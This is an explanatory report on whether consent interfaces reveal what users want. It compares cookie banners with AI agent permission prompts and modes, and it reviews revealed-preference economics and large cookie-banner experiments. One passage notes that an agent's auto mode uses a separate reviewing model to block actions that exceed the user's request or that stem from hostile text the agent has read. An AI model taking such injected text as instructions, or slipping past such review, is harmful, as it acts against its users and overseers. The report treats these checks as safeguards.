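# Whether Notice and Consent Interfaces Can Elicit What Users Want From AI Agents

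## From cookie banners to agent permission prompts

Under notice and consent, an organisation tells a person what it intends to do with something that belongs to them, and treats their agreement as permission. Hospitals do this before an operation, and websites do it before they track a visitor, usually in a box with two or three buttons. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, now show similar boxes to ask whether they may open a website, read a mailbox or pay a bill. Researchers have spent years studying whether answers to cookie notices show what visitors want, and more recently they have begun to study the answers people give to agents.

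Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes permissive consent as consent that releases other people from duties. For example, a patient's agreement releases a surgeon from the duty not to cut into them. Philosophers debate how informed, free and competent the patient must be for the agreement to do this. They also debate whether a state of mind is enough for consent or some outward behaviour is needed, and what determines the range of actions that a given consent covers. The last two questions matter for software because a program detects only outward behaviour, such as a click on "Allow", which is the same whether the person weighed the request or wanted the box to go away.

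Legal systems differ in their default, meaning what happens if the user makes no choice. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* that privacy law in the United States relies on "notice and choice": an organisation publishes a privacy notice, and users choose by agreeing, by objecting or simply by continuing to use the service. In most other countries the default is reversed. The norm there is opt-in consent, so the organisation has to wait until the user agrees. European law, the source of most cookie notices, also requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous".

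### The parts of a consent banner

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads later. Some cookies keep the visitor logged in, while others let advertising networks recognise the same browser on many sites. A website uses a consent banner to ask the visitor to accept, refuse or customise this tracking.

The *Report of the work undertaken by the Cookie Banner Taskforce* (2023) shows how cookie banners are typically laid out. The taskforce reviewed a batch of complaints about banners for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's privacy regulators coordinate. A banner's first screen says that the site uses cookies and has a button to accept them. It may also have a button to refuse, and it usually has one marked "Settings" or something similar. "Settings" opens a second screen, with a box for each category of cookie or a list of purposes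 such as "Select personalised ads". Cookies that are "strictly necessary" for the site to work need no consent, and these include the cookie that stores the visitor's answer. It is harder to decide which other cookies are strictly necessary. The taskforce noted that the features of cookies change regularly, and that the available tools can list a site's cookies but cannot check what they are for.

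Many banners also have a cross in the corner that closes the box, but visitors can't tell from the symbol whether clicking it also accepts or refuses tracking. The taskforce held that consent requires a positive action by the user, which suggests that closing the box should leave tracking off. Once visitors have consented, the site should give them an easy way to withdraw, such as a small icon that hovers on every page and reopens the settings.

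This leaves designers a good deal of room. The taskforce declined to impose a general standard for colours or contrast, so a site may print "Accept" on a bright button and "Refuse" on a dull one. Another may put refusal on the second screen, a tactic researchers call obstruction. The French regulator, CNIL, recommends a plainer design. In *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) built a banner to that recommendation, with "Accept all" and "Decline all" on the same screen in the same size and style. A banner of this kind is called a neutral banner, and it is the natural baseline for comparing the others.

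### An agent books a trip

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of proposed permission systems, defines AI agents as systems that combine a large language model with other software to call and run external tools. A language model on its own produces only text. In an agent, the surrounding software reads some of that text as a request, such as to search a mailbox or delete a file, carries it out, and returns the result to the model, which then selects the next step. Each such operation is a tool call. When the software shows a permission prompt, it holds the tool call until the user allows or denies it.

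Suppose a traveller asks ChatGPT to book a flight and a hotel for a conference whose dates are in an email. ChatGPT first searches the mailbox. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the user may then see a card that describes the app and the proposed action. The choices can include "Deny", "Allow once", which covers this search, and "Always allow", which covers supported future actions through the same account without further prompts. A traveller who chooses "Always allow" with only this conference in mind therefore also lets ChatGPT search emails that arrive later. A traveller who has already chosen "Allow read actions" in the settings sees no card for this search, because ChatGPT then prompts only before it makes changes.

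The agent now needs to use an airline's website. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a remote computer and, by default, asks for permission before visiting a new site. If the airline requires an account, the agent pauses while the traveller types a password into a form that the model cannot read. Permission to visit the site does not cover confirming a booking or making a payment. The agent is designed to stop again before these steps because they may be hard to reverse or may commit the user financially. A single instruction has now produced requests about a mailbox, a website, a password and a payment, and the agent has not yet booked the hotel.

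Other companies handle the payment differently. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases among the actions its browser agent may not take, even with the user's permission. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes an agent that shows a plan before it starts, aims to ask for confirmation before it submits a form or sends a message, and may hand the final transaction to the user. Google also tells users that they are responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases. A user who asks an agent to book a hotel room may therefore get a permission prompt, a refusal or a request to complete the payment themselves, depending on the product.

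No single rule would suit every traveller. Michael and Roesner give the example of a product that blocks passport details from going to any website except those of recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for a customer who wants a specialist travel service to have the details, and too loose for someone who never wants them shared. The product therefore has to find out what each customer wants, and current products mostly do this through prompts and settings.

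### Permission modes

A user who had to approve every step would gain little from delegating, so products offer permission modes, settings that fix how much an agent may do before it has to ask. The table compares four of them as they stood in late 2026. It includes Claude Code, which is Anthropic's programming agent, and OpenAI's *Permission modes*, which covers the desktop version of ChatGPT. That version can work on files on the user's own computer.

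| Product | The user decides | A model decides | No approval step | Usual starting mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser (access to websites) | Always ask | Auto approve | Always allow | The user decides |
| ChatGPT desktop app | Default permissions | Auto-review | Full access | The user decides, outside the agent's own workspace |
| Claude in Chrome | Manually approve | Automatically approve | Skip all approvals | A model decides, in the newer side panel |
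| Claude Code | Manual | Auto | Bypass permissions | A model decides, in interactive sessions |

The newest feature compared with cookie banners is automated review, in the middle column, where a model rather than the user decides whether each action may run. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model blocks actions that go beyond the user's request or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. It adds that the mode reduces prompts but doesn't guarantee safety. A user who never opens the settings may therefore have handed most approvals to a model, which is a larger consequence than most website defaults have.

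Claude Code also has modes that the table leaves out. "Accept edits", for example, lets the agent change files in its working folder and run common file commands there, including some that delete files, without asking. "Plan" makes the agent investigate and propose changes, and normally keeps it from editing until the user approves the plan. Some products also let users set permissions for each tool. Michael and Roesner found the options "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" in the Claude chatbot.

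A permission label can sound broader than the permission it grants, so users also need to know the exceptions to understand what they are agreeing to. When a user selects "Always allow actions on this site" in Claude in Chrome, the agent still asks before downloading a file or entering potentially sensitive information into a page. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, "Always allow" lets the agent open every website but does not authorize it to pay on any of them.

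### Permission to act and permission to use data

When the agent has finished, the conversation holds the dates of the trip, parts of the traveller's email and the address of the hotel. App permissions govern what the agent may do, while data-use settings govern what the provider may do with that record. OpenAI's instructions on app permissions state that these are separate from the controls for memory, data retention and model training. In ChatGPT, the main data-use setting is labelled "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains that on personal plans this setting applies to eligible conversation content, though some connected apps have extra restrictions that exclude their information. OpenAI does not train on data from business workspaces by default.

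When an agent has access to email, the permission prompt determines whether it may open the message with the conference dates. Whether the passage it copied into the conversation may later be used to train a model depends on the data-use setting, the source of the information and the provider's own rules. Changing the permission does not change the data-use setting, or vice versa. Disconnecting the mailbox stops future access through that connection, but it does not automatically delete the chats, files and memories that already contain what the agent read. Turning training off does not delete them either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, which describes a product the company has since withdrawn, promised that turning the setting off would keep new conversations and their screenshots out of training; earlier ones stayed in the history until the user deleted them.

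People can reasonably want any combination of permissions for what an agent does and how their data is used. One traveller might gladly let the agent pay but hate to have their emails used for training, while another might accept training but want to approve every charge. Some products do not allow every combination. As of March 2026, Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* listed "Keep Activity", a data setting, among the requirements for using the agent. Someone who turned it on to get a restaurant booking has revealed little about how they want their data used. Users can also check payments more easily, because a payment appears on a bank statement with a date and an amount, while they get no comparable record when a conversation enters a training set.

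Parties other than the provider also receive data. Kochar and colleagues trace a booking in which the user's agent reads a calendar and delegates the reservation to a travel company's agent. That agent passes the traveller's name and dates to a hotel's agent and uses a separate booking system. The two companies' agents and the booking system now all hold the name and dates, but the traveller typically knows only the first agent in the chain. On the open web, by contrast, every request leaves through the browser, so there is one place to attach a refusal.

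### Who asks, and what they gain

Whoever writes a consent request usually has a stake in the answer. Internet users often exchange their data for "free" services, according to Kochar and colleagues, and a website funded by advertising gains when a visitor clicks "Accept". The website also chooses the banner's colours, wording and number of screens.

An agent's provider has more mixed incentives. It gains from finished tasks, because people subscribe to agents that get things done, and perhaps from the purchases themselves. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) reported that OpenAI would take a small fee from the merchant on each purchase. A prompt that the user refuses or overlooks can hold up the task, so the provider has a reason to ask rarely and to make "Allow" easy to choose. But it also has a reason to ask, because it may lose the customer if its agent buys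 the wrong ticket or deletes the wrong folder. An advertising-funded site has no equally direct reason to worry about users consenting carelessly.

The provider's incentives on data look much more like the website's. Conversations can improve its models, and AI companies have started to sell advertising. OpenAI states that advertisers do not receive raw conversations or memories from ChatGPT, but Kochar and colleagues note that advertisers can install an OpenAI script on their own sites that reports page views and purchases to OpenAI. A provider that takes care over payments may not take equal care over how it asks about training.

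Bielova and colleagues observed in 2024 that there was no definite proof that consent banners, even in the format regulators recommend, allow people to express their true preferences. Agents add to the problem because each approval may cover more. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one high-level task may set off a cascade of smaller actions across several services and other agents, so a single yes may have to cover steps the user never saw. When the traveller clicks "Always allow" on the mailbox card, the click may reflect a considered wish to let the agent read the mail, but it may also reflect the button's position, the number of prompts that had already appeared that afternoon, or a belief that the booking would otherwise fail. Banners, prompts and data-use settings all raise the question of whether the answer depends on what the user wants or on how and when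 the interface asked.

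## When a click is evidence of a preference

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. By this reasoning, a visitor who clicks "Accept" would rather let the site track them than not. The reasoning fails when people's answers depend on how the question is presented. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) examines how much choices can still reveal in that case. In its main example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. If the company needs permission first, 40% of customers give it. If the company may go ahead unless customers object, 65% let it. Customers decide under both policies, but a majority seems to oppose the data use under the first and support it under the second.

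The default in this example is a frame, a feature of the presentation that should not change what the person wants. The order and colour of buttons are frames too. A consistent chooser picks the same option under every frame compared.

### Five tests

A click is good evidence of a preference if it passes five tests:

1. The person would make the same choice if only the frame changed.
2. They know what each option does.
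3. The choice matches what they say they want when someone asks them separately.
4. They remember the choice and do not regret it.
5. Refusing costs them no more time or effort than accepting.

Researchers can rarely apply all five to the same click, and the results can conflict. For instance, consistent clicks are weak evidence of a preference if the user doesn't understand the choice. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, the economist Bernheim (2016) defends respecting people's choices, except those that rest on a misunderstanding. He gives the example of Norma, who likes bananas more than apples and apples more than pears. She picks a yellow box of pears over a red box of apples because she wrongly remembers that the yellow one holds bananas. Her choice of box is a mistake and doesn't show that she prefers pears to apples.

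Buttons are like Norma's boxes, because people want them only for what they lead to. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) found in a US experiment that 52% of participants thought closing a banner with the cross rejected cookies, although most American websites treat it as acceptance. Someone who believed this and wanted to reject cookies could consistently close every banner, whatever its layout, and get the opposite of what they wanted.

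Asking people separately what they want provides a check on their clicks, but Bernheim points out that their answers depend on how they understand the question and how they would like to appear. An answer and a choice can also differ when both are sensible. At a party, Norma says she would be happier with wine, but she takes a soda because she has to drive home. In Farronato and colleagues' data, people who said they valued privacy highly were only 7 percentage points more likely to reject all cookies. The banners may have distorted their choices, or they may value privacy in general but not mind cookies on a site they trust.

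Memory and regret together are better evidence of what a user wanted than either is alone. *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2020) found that a highlighted "select all" button led students to accept more, recall their choice less accurately and regret it more often, which suggests that many of the extra acceptances were not deliberate. Regret alone is weaker evidence, since a traveller who gave an agent exactly the permission they meant to give may still regret the booking if the airline later cancels the flight.

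The equal-effort test concerns the interface, while the other tests concern the user. If accepting takes one click and refusing takes three, a user may click "Accept" only to avoid the extra clicks.

### When a person's choices conflict

Suppose a user lets an agent read their email when "Allow" is the highlighted button, but not when "Deny" is. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes a way to handle such conflicts without deciding which answer is the true one. It separates the options from "ancillary conditions", such as the default or the moment of choice, which may affect behaviour but not whether the person is better off. One option is unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available.

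A user who denies access under every version of the prompt has unambiguously chosen denial. If the answer depends on which option is highlighted, the criterion ranks neither option above the other, and Bernheim and Rangel advise accepting the ambiguity. The criterion never ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, and it never ranks another available option above the one a person chose. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other criterion with this second property ranks fewer options.

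Bernheim describes someone whose minimum selling price for an object ranges from $3 to $5, depending on how the choice is framed. The object is worth between $3 and $5 to that person, which is precise enough for many decisions. But a permission prompt has only two options, so if a user's choice reverses even once when the framing changes, the clicks don't show which option the user prefers.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore let an analyst discard some choices before applying the criterion, such as those made in situations that confuse or manipulate people. They want analysts to state their reasons and base them on objective criteria where possible, to keep them from simply discarding choices they dislike. The tests of understanding, memory and equal effort can provide such reasons. If users misunderstood one version of a prompt, or had to click three times to refuse, the analyst has grounds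 to discard those answers and rely on a version without these faults.

### Counting consistent choosers

A website or agent normally shows each user only one version of a request, so nobody can observe whether that user would have answered another version differently. Goldin and Reck address this problem by comparing groups who see different versions and looking at the people who reject the option their version favors.

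Suppose a share *a* of visitors accept on a banner that pushes them towards refusing, and a share *b* accept on one that pushes them towards accepting. Goldin and Reck assume that the banner's push, or frame, does not change which outcome people prefer, and that the banner a visitor sees is unrelated to how that visitor tends to choose, which random assignment guarantees. They also assume that people who would choose the same option on both banners prefer it, and that nobody would accept only on the banner that pushes towards refusing.

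Anyone who accepts on the banner that favours refusal would then also accept on the other, so a share *a* always accepts. By the same logic, the 1 − *b* who refuse on the banner that favours acceptance would refuse on both. The remaining *b* − *a* switch. Consistent choosers make up *a* + 1 − *b* of all visitors, and the share of them who prefer to accept is:

*a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*)

In the internet company example, 40% of customers always agree and 35% always refuse, so 53% (0.40 / 0.75) of the consistent customers prefer to share their data.

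By the same logic, some clicks are better evidence than others. Under these assumptions, a customer who objects when the default is sharing has revealed a preference, while one who lets the default stand may want to share or may be a switcher. Under that default, 65% of customers share, and more than a third of them (25% of all customers) are switchers.

The estimate can be wrong if its assumptions fail. If people make the same mistake on both banners, as with the cross in the corner, the formula can count the mistake as a preference. If some people choose the opposite of what each banner encourages, the formula counts half of them as consistent acceptors and half as consistent refusers, which pulls the estimate towards 50%.

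### From consistent choosers to everyone

The formula provides no information about the preferences of the switchers, whose answers the designer controls. The share of the population that prefers acceptance is *a* if all switchers would rather refuse and *b* if all of them would rather accept, so the true share is between *a* and *b*, or between 40% and 65% in the company's case. Narrowing this range requires a further assumption about how switchers differ from everyone else.

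The simplest assumption is that sensitivity to the frame is unrelated to preference, in which case the 53% would apply to all customers. Goldin and Reck expect this assumption to fail in many cases, and they show why with data from a large American company that changed its pension plan. When new employees had to sign up, 49% did. After the company began enrolling them unless they objected, 86% took part. By the formula, 63% of employees were consistent, and 78% of those preferred to join. But groups of employees with more consistent choosers also showed a stronger preference for joining, so the switchers were probably less keen to join.

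Goldin and Reck then assumed only that consistent and inconsistent employees of the same age, sex, race and income had similar preferences, and estimated that 75% of the whole workforce wanted the pension. A model in which people stay with the default when changing it isn't worth the effort gave 69%. Both estimates imply that most employees wanted it, but the exact figure depends on why people follow defaults.

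A researcher can also try to change how sensitive people are to the frame without changing what they want, such as by giving them more time. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with invented figures for the internet company. The share of customers who choose consistently rises from 75% to 95%, and the share who always agree rises from 40% to 45%. The customers who were consistent from the start would have been a poor guide to the newly consistent ones. Just over half of the first group (40 of 75 percentage points) prefer to share their data, compared with a quarter of the second (5 of 20).

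### A worked example with hidden buttons

The calculation in this table is the report's own. It applies Goldin and Reck's formula to the experiment by Farronato and colleagues. Some cookie banners in the experiment left "Accept" off the first screen, and others left off "Reject". Participants first visited a set of assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week.

| | Assigned websites | Ordinary browsing |
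|---|---|---|
| Accepted when "Accept" was hidden (*a*) | 19% | 18% |
| Accepted when "Reject" was hidden (*b*) | 73% | 66% |
| Switched (*b* − *a*) | 54% | 48% |
| Consistent (*a* + 1 − *b*) | 46% | 52% |
| Consistent choosers who accept | 41% | 35% |

These percentages are shares of banners shown, not of people, because each participant saw different layouts on different sites. On the assigned websites, roughly 54% of answers depended on which button was hidden, and 41% of the consistent answers were acceptances. When both buttons were on the first screen, 65% of answers were acceptances. If choices on that banner matched what everyone wanted, users must have preferred to accept in about 85% of the cases where the answer depended on the hidden button, far more than the 41% among consistent answers.

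The extra click probably explains much of the difference. A button's colour adds no effort, but opening the settings took about four seconds longer. A visitor who slightly prefers to refuse may sensibly accept to save the time, and one who slightly prefers to accept may sensibly refuse or close the box. Under Goldin and Reck's definition, an extra click can still count as a frame if it doesn't change which outcome the person would rather end up with. But switching may then only show that the preference was too weak to justify four seconds of effort, so it isn't evidence of confusion or indifference. The consistent choosers are the people who cared enough to make that effort.

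Farronato and colleagues' model of the choices supports this explanation. They estimated that about 18% of visitors disliked tracking nearly twice as much as they disliked opening the settings, while everyone else preferred to accept, but by somewhat less than they disliked the extra click. Strong objectors are therefore overrepresented among the consistent choosers, so the 41% is a poor estimate of how many visitors want to accept. Under the formula's assumptions, that share could be anywhere from 19% to 73% of all visitors to the assigned websites.

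The result also depends on what counts as a refusal. In the table, visitors who closed the banner or accepted only some cookies count as not accepting. On the assigned websites, only about 6% explicitly rejected all cookies when "Reject" was hidden. With the 19% who accepted when "Accept" was hidden, that means only about a quarter of the banners got a clear yes or no that would have been the same on both layouts.

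### Preferences that form during the choice

Estimates of what switchers want assume that they had a preference before the banner appeared, which many psychologists doubt. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) argues that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. It compares this to a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them," meaning that his call is what makes a pitch a ball or a strike.

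Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people rank the same options differently depending on how they are asked to rank them. In a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered participants two bets. The safer one had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The riskier one had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and participants chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. The economists Grether and Plott tried to discredit such findings by testing 13 possible explanations, including that participants behave differently around psychologists, but the reversals persisted.

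If people form preferences about tracking or agent permissions only when asked, a better banner cannot uncover them. Even a neutral banner would influence the answer, though perhaps more fairly. Better statistics would not help with people whose choices change with the framing either. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that anyone who thinks these inconsistent choosers have no preference worth respecting should estimate preferences only for consistent choosers. Constructed preferences may also be short-lived. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that shifts in preference that arose during a decision had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If the same happens with permission prompts, a click on "Always allow" is a doubtful basis for granting access for months.

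Simonson (2008), in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that preference construction often matters but argues that the experiments exaggerate its role, because much of the evidence reflects how hard people find it to judge things in absolute terms and some of the best-known demonstrations used unusual tasks. In a later reply to commentators, Simonson adds that whether someone will like chili peppers is largely settled before they first taste one, though context can mask this. Bettman, Luce and Payne, in *Preference Construction and Preference Stability*, find this idea of an inherent preference unclear. They also argue that constructed preferences can be stable, since someone who works out their preference afresh each time will still reach the same answer if they weigh the same considerations in the same way.

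Bernheim accepts that preferences are constructed but still defends relying on choices. A person can be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, yet have no overall level of well-being until something makes them weigh these feelings together. When people choose for themselves, they weigh such feelings to pick what is best for them, which is also what a policy maker choosing on their behalf wants to know. Bernheim concludes that correctly informed choices deserve deference even if no "true preference" lies behind them, and that when such choices conflict, some questions will have no answer.

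This defence is more convincing for some decisions about agents than for others. Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Users get feedback on an agent's purchases but not on the use of their conversations for training, so their answers about training are more likely to keep depending on how the provider asks.

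Carlson and Bond (2006) suggest a remedy that does not rely on experience. They propose listing the features on which the options differ, such as the materials for the bottom of a backpack, before people choose. People would then form a view of each feature, which would protect their later decision from the influence of context. A data-use setting could do the same by listing who may read a conversation, how long the provider keeps it and what it may be used to train, before asking for a yes or no.

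## How defaults, layout and wording change choices on consent banners

Defaults can have a large effect on what people choose. One organ donation form may say "If you want to be an organ donor, please check here", while another asks people to tick the box if they don't want to be one. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) notes that sign-up rates are in the high nineties in countries where people have to opt out and far lower in countries where they have to opt in.

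The same researchers give three reasons for this in Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*. Keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as advice from whoever designed the form. And they may feel they already have the default option, which makes them reluctant to give it up. On a consent banner, a visitor may accept tracking because refusing takes an extra click, because a bright "Accept" button looks like the recommended answer, or because a box is already ticked and unticking it feels like a loss.

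Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants, that compared people who had to opt in with people who had to opt out. On average, the default shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, it raised uptake of the preselected option by about 27 percentage points. The researchers also checked whether journals had left out weak results and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing.

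The effect of defaults varied widely. Defaults clearly made people more likely to choose the preselected option in 46 datasets, had an unclear effect in ten, and put people off that option in two. The effect was larger for consumer decisions than for environmental ones, and larger when people saw the default as advice or as the status quo. Effort did not help explain the variation, perhaps because ticking a box is easy in most such studies.

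These averages are only a rough guide to consent banners. Many banners have no pre-ticked boxes, and the default applies only to visitors who close or ignore the banner. Designers influence everyone else through layout, colour and wording. Researchers call a design a dark pattern if it steers users towards a choice that serves the designer, and a bright pattern if it steers them towards the more private option.

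### Six banners on real websites

Farronato and colleagues tested several of these designs on real websites. They recruited American adults through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies, and their main sample had 563 participants. Each participant installed a browser extension that replaced websites' own consent banners with experimental ones and also showed banners on sites that had none. Where it could, the extension passed the participant's answer on to the website, so the clicks had real consequences. If a participant closed the banner with the cross, the website's own default applied.

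Participants first visited 20 assigned websites, ranging from Facebook and Amazon to little-known sites, and then browsed as usual for a week. For each new website in either phase, the extension picked one of six banners at random. The neutral banner listed "Settings", "Accept" and "Reject" in the same style. Two banners moved either "Reject" or "Accept" to the settings screen, and two others put one of those two buttons at the top. The sixth put "Accept" at the top in a bright colour and greyed out the rest.

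On the neutral banner, participants accepted all cookies 65% of the time on the assigned websites and 61% in ordinary browsing. The table covers ordinary browsing. Each row after the first gives the neutral banner's figures plus that design's estimated effect. In the remaining cases, participants accepted only some cookies.

| Banner | Accepted all | Refused all | Closed the banner |
|---|---|---|---|
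| Neutral | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject" only in the settings | 66% | 5% | 24% |
| "Accept" only in the settings | 18% | 23% | 52% |
| "Accept" at the top | 65% | 14% | 18% |
| "Reject" at the top | 61% | 16% | 20% |
| "Accept" at the top and highlighted | 64% | 12% | 20% |

Obstruction, which moves an option into the settings, had by far the largest effect. On the assigned websites, moving "Reject" there cut refusals by 74%, and moving "Accept" there cut acceptances by 71%. The effects were similar in ordinary browsing.

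When people couldn't see the button they wanted, many did not press the opposite one. On the assigned websites, moving "Reject" to the settings lowered refusals by 17.8 percentage points. Full acceptances rose by 8.3 points, partial acceptances by 5.6 and closed banners by 3.9. Fewer than half of the lost refusals became full acceptances, although on most American websites, closing the banner also leaves tracking on.

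When the "Accept" button was missing, fewer people accepted during ordinary browsing, mostly because they closed the banner instead. Most American websites would have kept tracking the visitors who closed it, even though this design looks like the most protective of the six.

Order and colour mattered much less. Placing "Accept" at the top raised acceptance by 3.8 points in ordinary browsing but had no clear effect on acceptance at the assigned websites. Greying out the other buttons had no measurable further effect. Most of the extra acceptances seem to have come from people who would otherwise have closed the banner, which suggests position mainly affects visitors paying little attention.

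Even people who accept tracking seem to want a visible way to refuse it. In autumn 2025, Farronato and colleagues surveyed 320 of their earlier participants, 471 other Americans and 471 Europeans. About 95% preferred a banner with "Reject" on the first screen to one without it.

### Closed banners, repetition and time

Participants closed the neutral banner 8% of the time on the assigned websites but 22% of the time in ordinary browsing, when they had other things to do. A closed banner is hard to interpret because 52% of participants wrongly thought that closing it refused cookies, 22% thought it accepted them, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer.

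Farronato and colleagues therefore counted closing a banner as whatever answer the participant thought it gave. By this count, participants meant to accept about 62% of the time and refuse 30%, with almost no difference between the assigned websites and ordinary browsing. People's intentions seem to have stayed much the same when they were busy, even though they pressed fewer buttons. Counting only clicks on "Reject" would have missed many people who believed they had refused.

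The experiment also tested whether more frequent banners change people's answers. Half of the participants saw a banner at most once every ten minutes, and the other half at most once an hour. The first group saw banners on 53% of the websites they visited and the second on 30%, but their choices did not differ measurably. The researchers caution that the difference in frequency may have been too small to reveal fatigue. The share of banners that participants closed rose by about two percentage points a day over the week, but the researchers think this most likely reflects fading interest in the study.

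Participants spent an average of 5.3 seconds on the neutral banner on the assigned websites and 7.3 seconds in ordinary browsing. They visited about 53 different websites a week, so a banner on each would have taken them about six and a half minutes a week. Moving "Reject" to the settings did not measurably raise the average time, presumably because few people went looking for it. Moving "Accept" there added one to two seconds.

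Answers also depended on the website and the person. Participants accepted about 10 percentage points more often on websites they normally visited than on ones they had never heard of, and less often on adult, political and government websites than on shopping sites. Differences between people were more than five times as large as differences between websites. On the neutral banner alone, 31% of participants gave different answers on different websites. Across all six designs, 69% did, though they had more chances to vary because they saw more banners.

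### A French experiment with stronger nudges

Bielova and colleagues tested a different set of designs on 3,947 people in France, in an experiment meant to inform the French regulator, CNIL. Participants thought they were taking part in market research. They looked up product details on three fictitious shopping websites, which sold record players, a coffee machine and a Bluetooth speaker. A prize draw rewarded correct answers, so that participants would concentrate on the products as real shoppers do.

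Each participant saw one of six banners on the first two websites, then the neutral banner on the third, and then answered a survey. One banner put refusal on a second screen. Two others reversed the button colours to highlight either "Accept" or "Decline", keeping both buttons equally legible. Another used traffic-light colours and familiar symbols, such as a shield, to present refusal as the safer option. The last changed the button text to "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked".

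The table shows how many participants refused or customised cookies on the first website and on the third. It also shows how many were satisfied with their first choice when the survey reminded them of it.

| Banner on the first two websites | Refused or customised, first website | Refused or customised, third website (neutral banner) | Satisfied with first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17% | 19% | 54% |
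| Refusal on the second screen | 4% | 10% | 44% |
| "Accept" highlighted | 18% | No clear difference from neutral | 55% |
| "Decline" highlighted | 34% | 30% | 58% |
| Traffic-light colours | 38% | 27% | 64% |
| Buttons that mention tracking | 47% | 36% | 64% |

Obstruction again had a large effect, and people who did refuse on the second screen took up to 17 seconds to do so. But here colours and wording also had large effects. Highlighting "Decline" doubled the refusal rate, and buttons that mentioned tracking nearly tripled it.

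The French participants accepted the neutral banner more often than the Americans did (83% against 61% to 65%), partly because the French could not continue without making a choice, while the Americans could close the banner. Among the Americans who made a choice in ordinary browsing, about 78% accepted everything, close to the French figure.

A neutral banner doesn't guarantee an unbiased measure of preferences, because visitors bring habits from other websites. All participants saw the same neutral banner on the third website, but 10% refused or customised in one group and 36% in another, depending on the two banners they had seen before. Bielova and colleagues suggest that years of dark patterns may have taught people to accept.

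It is unclear how long such effects last. The French experiment took about seven minutes on average, and the researchers regard their results as an upper limit on how much of the effect survives. Farronato and colleagues found no sign of carry-over in their pilot tests, possibly because their participants saw a mixture of designs, while the French participants saw the same design twice in a row.

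### Why the results on colour disagree

The two experiments' results on colour seem to conflict because the experiments mostly tested different designs. The American banners never highlighted "Reject", and the closest design only moved it to the top. Both experiments tested a highlighted "Accept" button and found little or no effect.

Earlier results on highlighting are more mixed. According to Bielova and colleagues, Utz and colleagues (2019) found that 79% of German users accepted when "Accept" was highlighted and 72% when it was not, but did not report whether chance could explain the gap. Graßl and colleagues (2021) found no clear effect from highlighting either button among British users, and neither did Berens and colleagues (2022), who tested each banner on about 100 people. But Machuletz and Böhme's highlighted "select all" button did increase acceptance.

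Small samples explain some of this disagreement. A study with 100 people per banner can reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more. The French experiment could detect differences of about 6 points, and the American one, with more than 23,000 recorded choices, could detect even smaller ones. A real effect of 3 or 4 points may therefore appear only in the largest study. Even the 17-point effect of highlighting "Decline" in France is close to the limit of what Berens and colleagues could have detected.

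Early work on obstruction had the same problem. In a test of 40 American students, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) found that moving the refuse button to a second screen cut refusals from 45% to 23%. Graßl and colleagues found no clear effect from the same change. The two larger experiments have since settled whether moving the button reduces refusals.

Some studies changed more than colour. The "select all" button in Machuletz and Böhme's study saved people the work of choosing purposes one by one, so they may have clicked it to save effort as well as because it was highlighted.

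Habit may explain why highlighting "Decline" worked in France while highlighting "Accept" did not. On the neutral banner, 83% of participants already accepted, so a brighter "Accept" button could change few choices. Half of the participants who accepted said they did so out of habit. Bielova and colleagues suggest that the highlighted "Decline" button, which was unusual, may have surprised people into reconsidering. Others may have taken the highlighted button as a recommendation.

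If highlighting "Accept" has only a weak effect on cookie banners because people already click it out of habit, highlighting "Allow" on an AI agent's permission prompt could have a stronger one. Permission prompts are newer than cookie banners, and many users have not yet formed a habit of pressing "Allow".

### How many people want tracking?

Privacy campaigners often say that only about 3% of people want to accept cookies. The Austrian group noyb has used this figure in its campaign against misleading banners, and attributes it to the industry rather than to its own survey. Campaigners usually quote it without the question or sample behind it, so it is hard to know what it measures. It does not match any of the acceptance rates in the experiments described here.

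The table shows it alongside figures with a clearer meaning. The American figures come from Farronato and colleagues, and the French ones come from Bielova and colleagues.

| Share | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 3% | People who "want" to accept cookies, according to campaigners |
| 7% | Americans who allowed advertising cookies, among those who accepted only some types |
| 18–19% | American acceptances when "Accept" was only in the settings |
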